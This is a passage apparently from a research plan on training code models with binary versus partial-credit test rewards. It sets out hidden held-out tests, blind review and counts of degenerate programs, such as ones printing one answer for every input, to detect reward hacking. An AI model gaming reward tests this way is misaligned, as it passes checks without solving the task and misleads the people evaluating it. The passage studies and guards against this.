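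The researchers would randomly split each problem's tests, use one part for the reward, and hide the other. A program that passes all the reward tests but fails a hidden one either exploits the reward tests or is a genuine attempt with a bug. To tell the two apart, reviewers would read a sample of these programs without knowing which reward produced each one. For partial-credit rewards, the researchers would also count programs that earn reward without attempting the problem, such as those that print the same answer for every input. Final scores would come from the hidden tests and a benchmark from a different source.

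If partial credit helps models solve problems they can't learn from the binary reward, its advantage should be largest in the groups of problems with the lowest starting success rates, and it should last until training ends. An advantage that appears in every group and then fades would mean only that the model learned faster. If models trained on the pass-rate reward do better on the reward tests but not on the hidden tests, they have learned to pass those particular reward tests.
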